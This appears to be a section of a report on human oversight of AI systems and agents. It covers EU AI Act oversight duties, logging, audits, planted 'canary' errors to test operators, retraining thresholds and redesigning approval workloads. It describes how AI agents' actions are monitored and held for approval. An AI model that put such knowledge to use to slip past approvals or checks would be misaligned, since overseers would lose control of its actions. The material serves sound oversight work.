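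The decision to relax approvals depends on knowing how reliable the agent is. If overseers miss its errors and the organisation counts every approved action as a success, poor oversight will make the agent look ready for more freedom. The organisation should therefore base the decision on independent checks of the agent's work, not on the approval rate.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties that address some of these concerns. It distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

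| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate the system for them |
| 14, human oversight | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26, use of the system | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

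Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, but amendments have weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI literate. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on small companies in particular.

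Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits and to notice when it behaves abnormally. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any system logs under their control for at least six months.

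The amendments postponed these duties without changing their wording. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

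None of these articles requires an employer to test whether overseers can catch the system's errors. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for such a test, since faulty advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training.

A more serious criticism is that duties like these can place blame on people who cannot perform them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. An organisation that can point to a human overseer may also feel less need for other safeguards.

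The Act partly addresses this criticism, because Article 26 places the duty on the organisation and requires it to give overseers authority and support as well as training. But the article does not specify how much support is enough. An employer could train someone and then give them far more decisions than they can check. If an accident followed, the records would show that a trained person had approved the action.

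Training records can protect an employer without showing that its overseers could do their job. *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, recommends that organisations record their training, evaluate whether it met its aims and update it as systems change. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. An employer that wants to know whether its overseers can do the job should also record how many decisions each overseer faces, how much time they have for each decision, and how many errors they catch.

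### What to log

For each decision, a supervisor should log:

- the version of the system and what it produced
- what the operator decided, and how long it took
- which evidence the operator looked at
- whether the decision later proved right, if anyone found out

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for operators who review faster while the work stays just as complex, disagree with the system less often, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove that oversight has got worse. An operator may review faster because they have become more skilled, or disagree less because the system has improved.

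To tell the difference, the supervisor needs cases with a known answer. One source is an audit, in which an expert rechecks a random sample of the outputs that operators accepted or rejected. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 accepted outputs has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance.

In a few of these cases, operators can also write down their own answer before seeing the system's. The supervisor can then calculate the two reliance ratios, which is seldom possible from ordinary service records.

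Supervisors can also test whether operators catch mistakes by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in the system's output. Software must remove any planted error the operator misses before it can do harm. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, or operators will learn to recognise them and still miss the real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that operators may try to raise their scores instead of overseeing well. Supervisors can reduce both risks by telling operators that planted errors exist, and by using the results to arrange breaks and training instead of to set pay. An operator who fears punishment for missing a planted error may reject anything that looks slightly odd, so supervisors should also log needless rejections.

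### When to retrain and when to redesign

A supervisor can work out the effects of a proposed retraining threshold, although no study has established the right one. Suppose each operator receives ten planted errors over a few months. Operators normally catch 90% of planted errors, and the supervisor wants to find anyone who has fallen to 60%.

| Retrain after | Operators at 60% who are flagged | Operators at 90% who are flagged |
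|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses out of 10 | 83% | 7% |
| 4 or more misses out of 10 | 62% | 1% |

If the retraining is a half-hour refresher, the lower threshold is better because little is lost when a good operator takes it unnecessarily. If it means taking someone off the job for a week, the supervisor could use the higher threshold or plant more errors before deciding. If the same error could kill someone in service, the supervisor should talk to the operator after a single miss.

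An update that introduces a serious error in cases operators normally accept should trigger training, regardless of anyone's score. Operators should learn about the error before the new version goes live, and practise on cases that show it. They need this training even if the update has a high compatibility score, because that score counts harmless and deadly new errors equally.

The pattern of misses can help a supervisor choose the remedy. If operators do well early in a shift and badly at the end, they need breaks or shorter shifts. If one operator misses a kind of failure that colleagues catch, retraining that operator on it makes sense. If most operators miss it, the supervisor should first check whether they have a usable cue and, if not, ask for a change to the display or the system.

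Sheer volume is another reason to redesign the job. An operator who faces 400 approvals a day and needs two minutes for each would have to work for more than 13 hours. Teaching this operator more about the system might shorten some reviews, but it could not make the job possible. The organisation could instead:

- block the agent from taking the most dangerous actions
- let it take harmless, reversible actions without asking
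- have software check anything that doesn't require judgement
- group related actions so that a person can review them together
- assign more people

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that when an agent's action is awaiting approval, only the actions that depend on it should pause while the rest continue. This removes one incentive for organisations to cut back on approvals. The agent should reassess the paused actions before carrying them out, because the situation may have changed.

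Operators also need a way to get recurring faults fixed. In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Banks argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. This theory has not been tested as a programme, but it suggests that when several operators report the same error, the supervisor should take it to the developers instead of only adding another warning to the course.

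If operators still cannot catch the serious errors in time after these changes, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It should restrict the system to work where its errors do little harm, or where something other than the operator can stop them.
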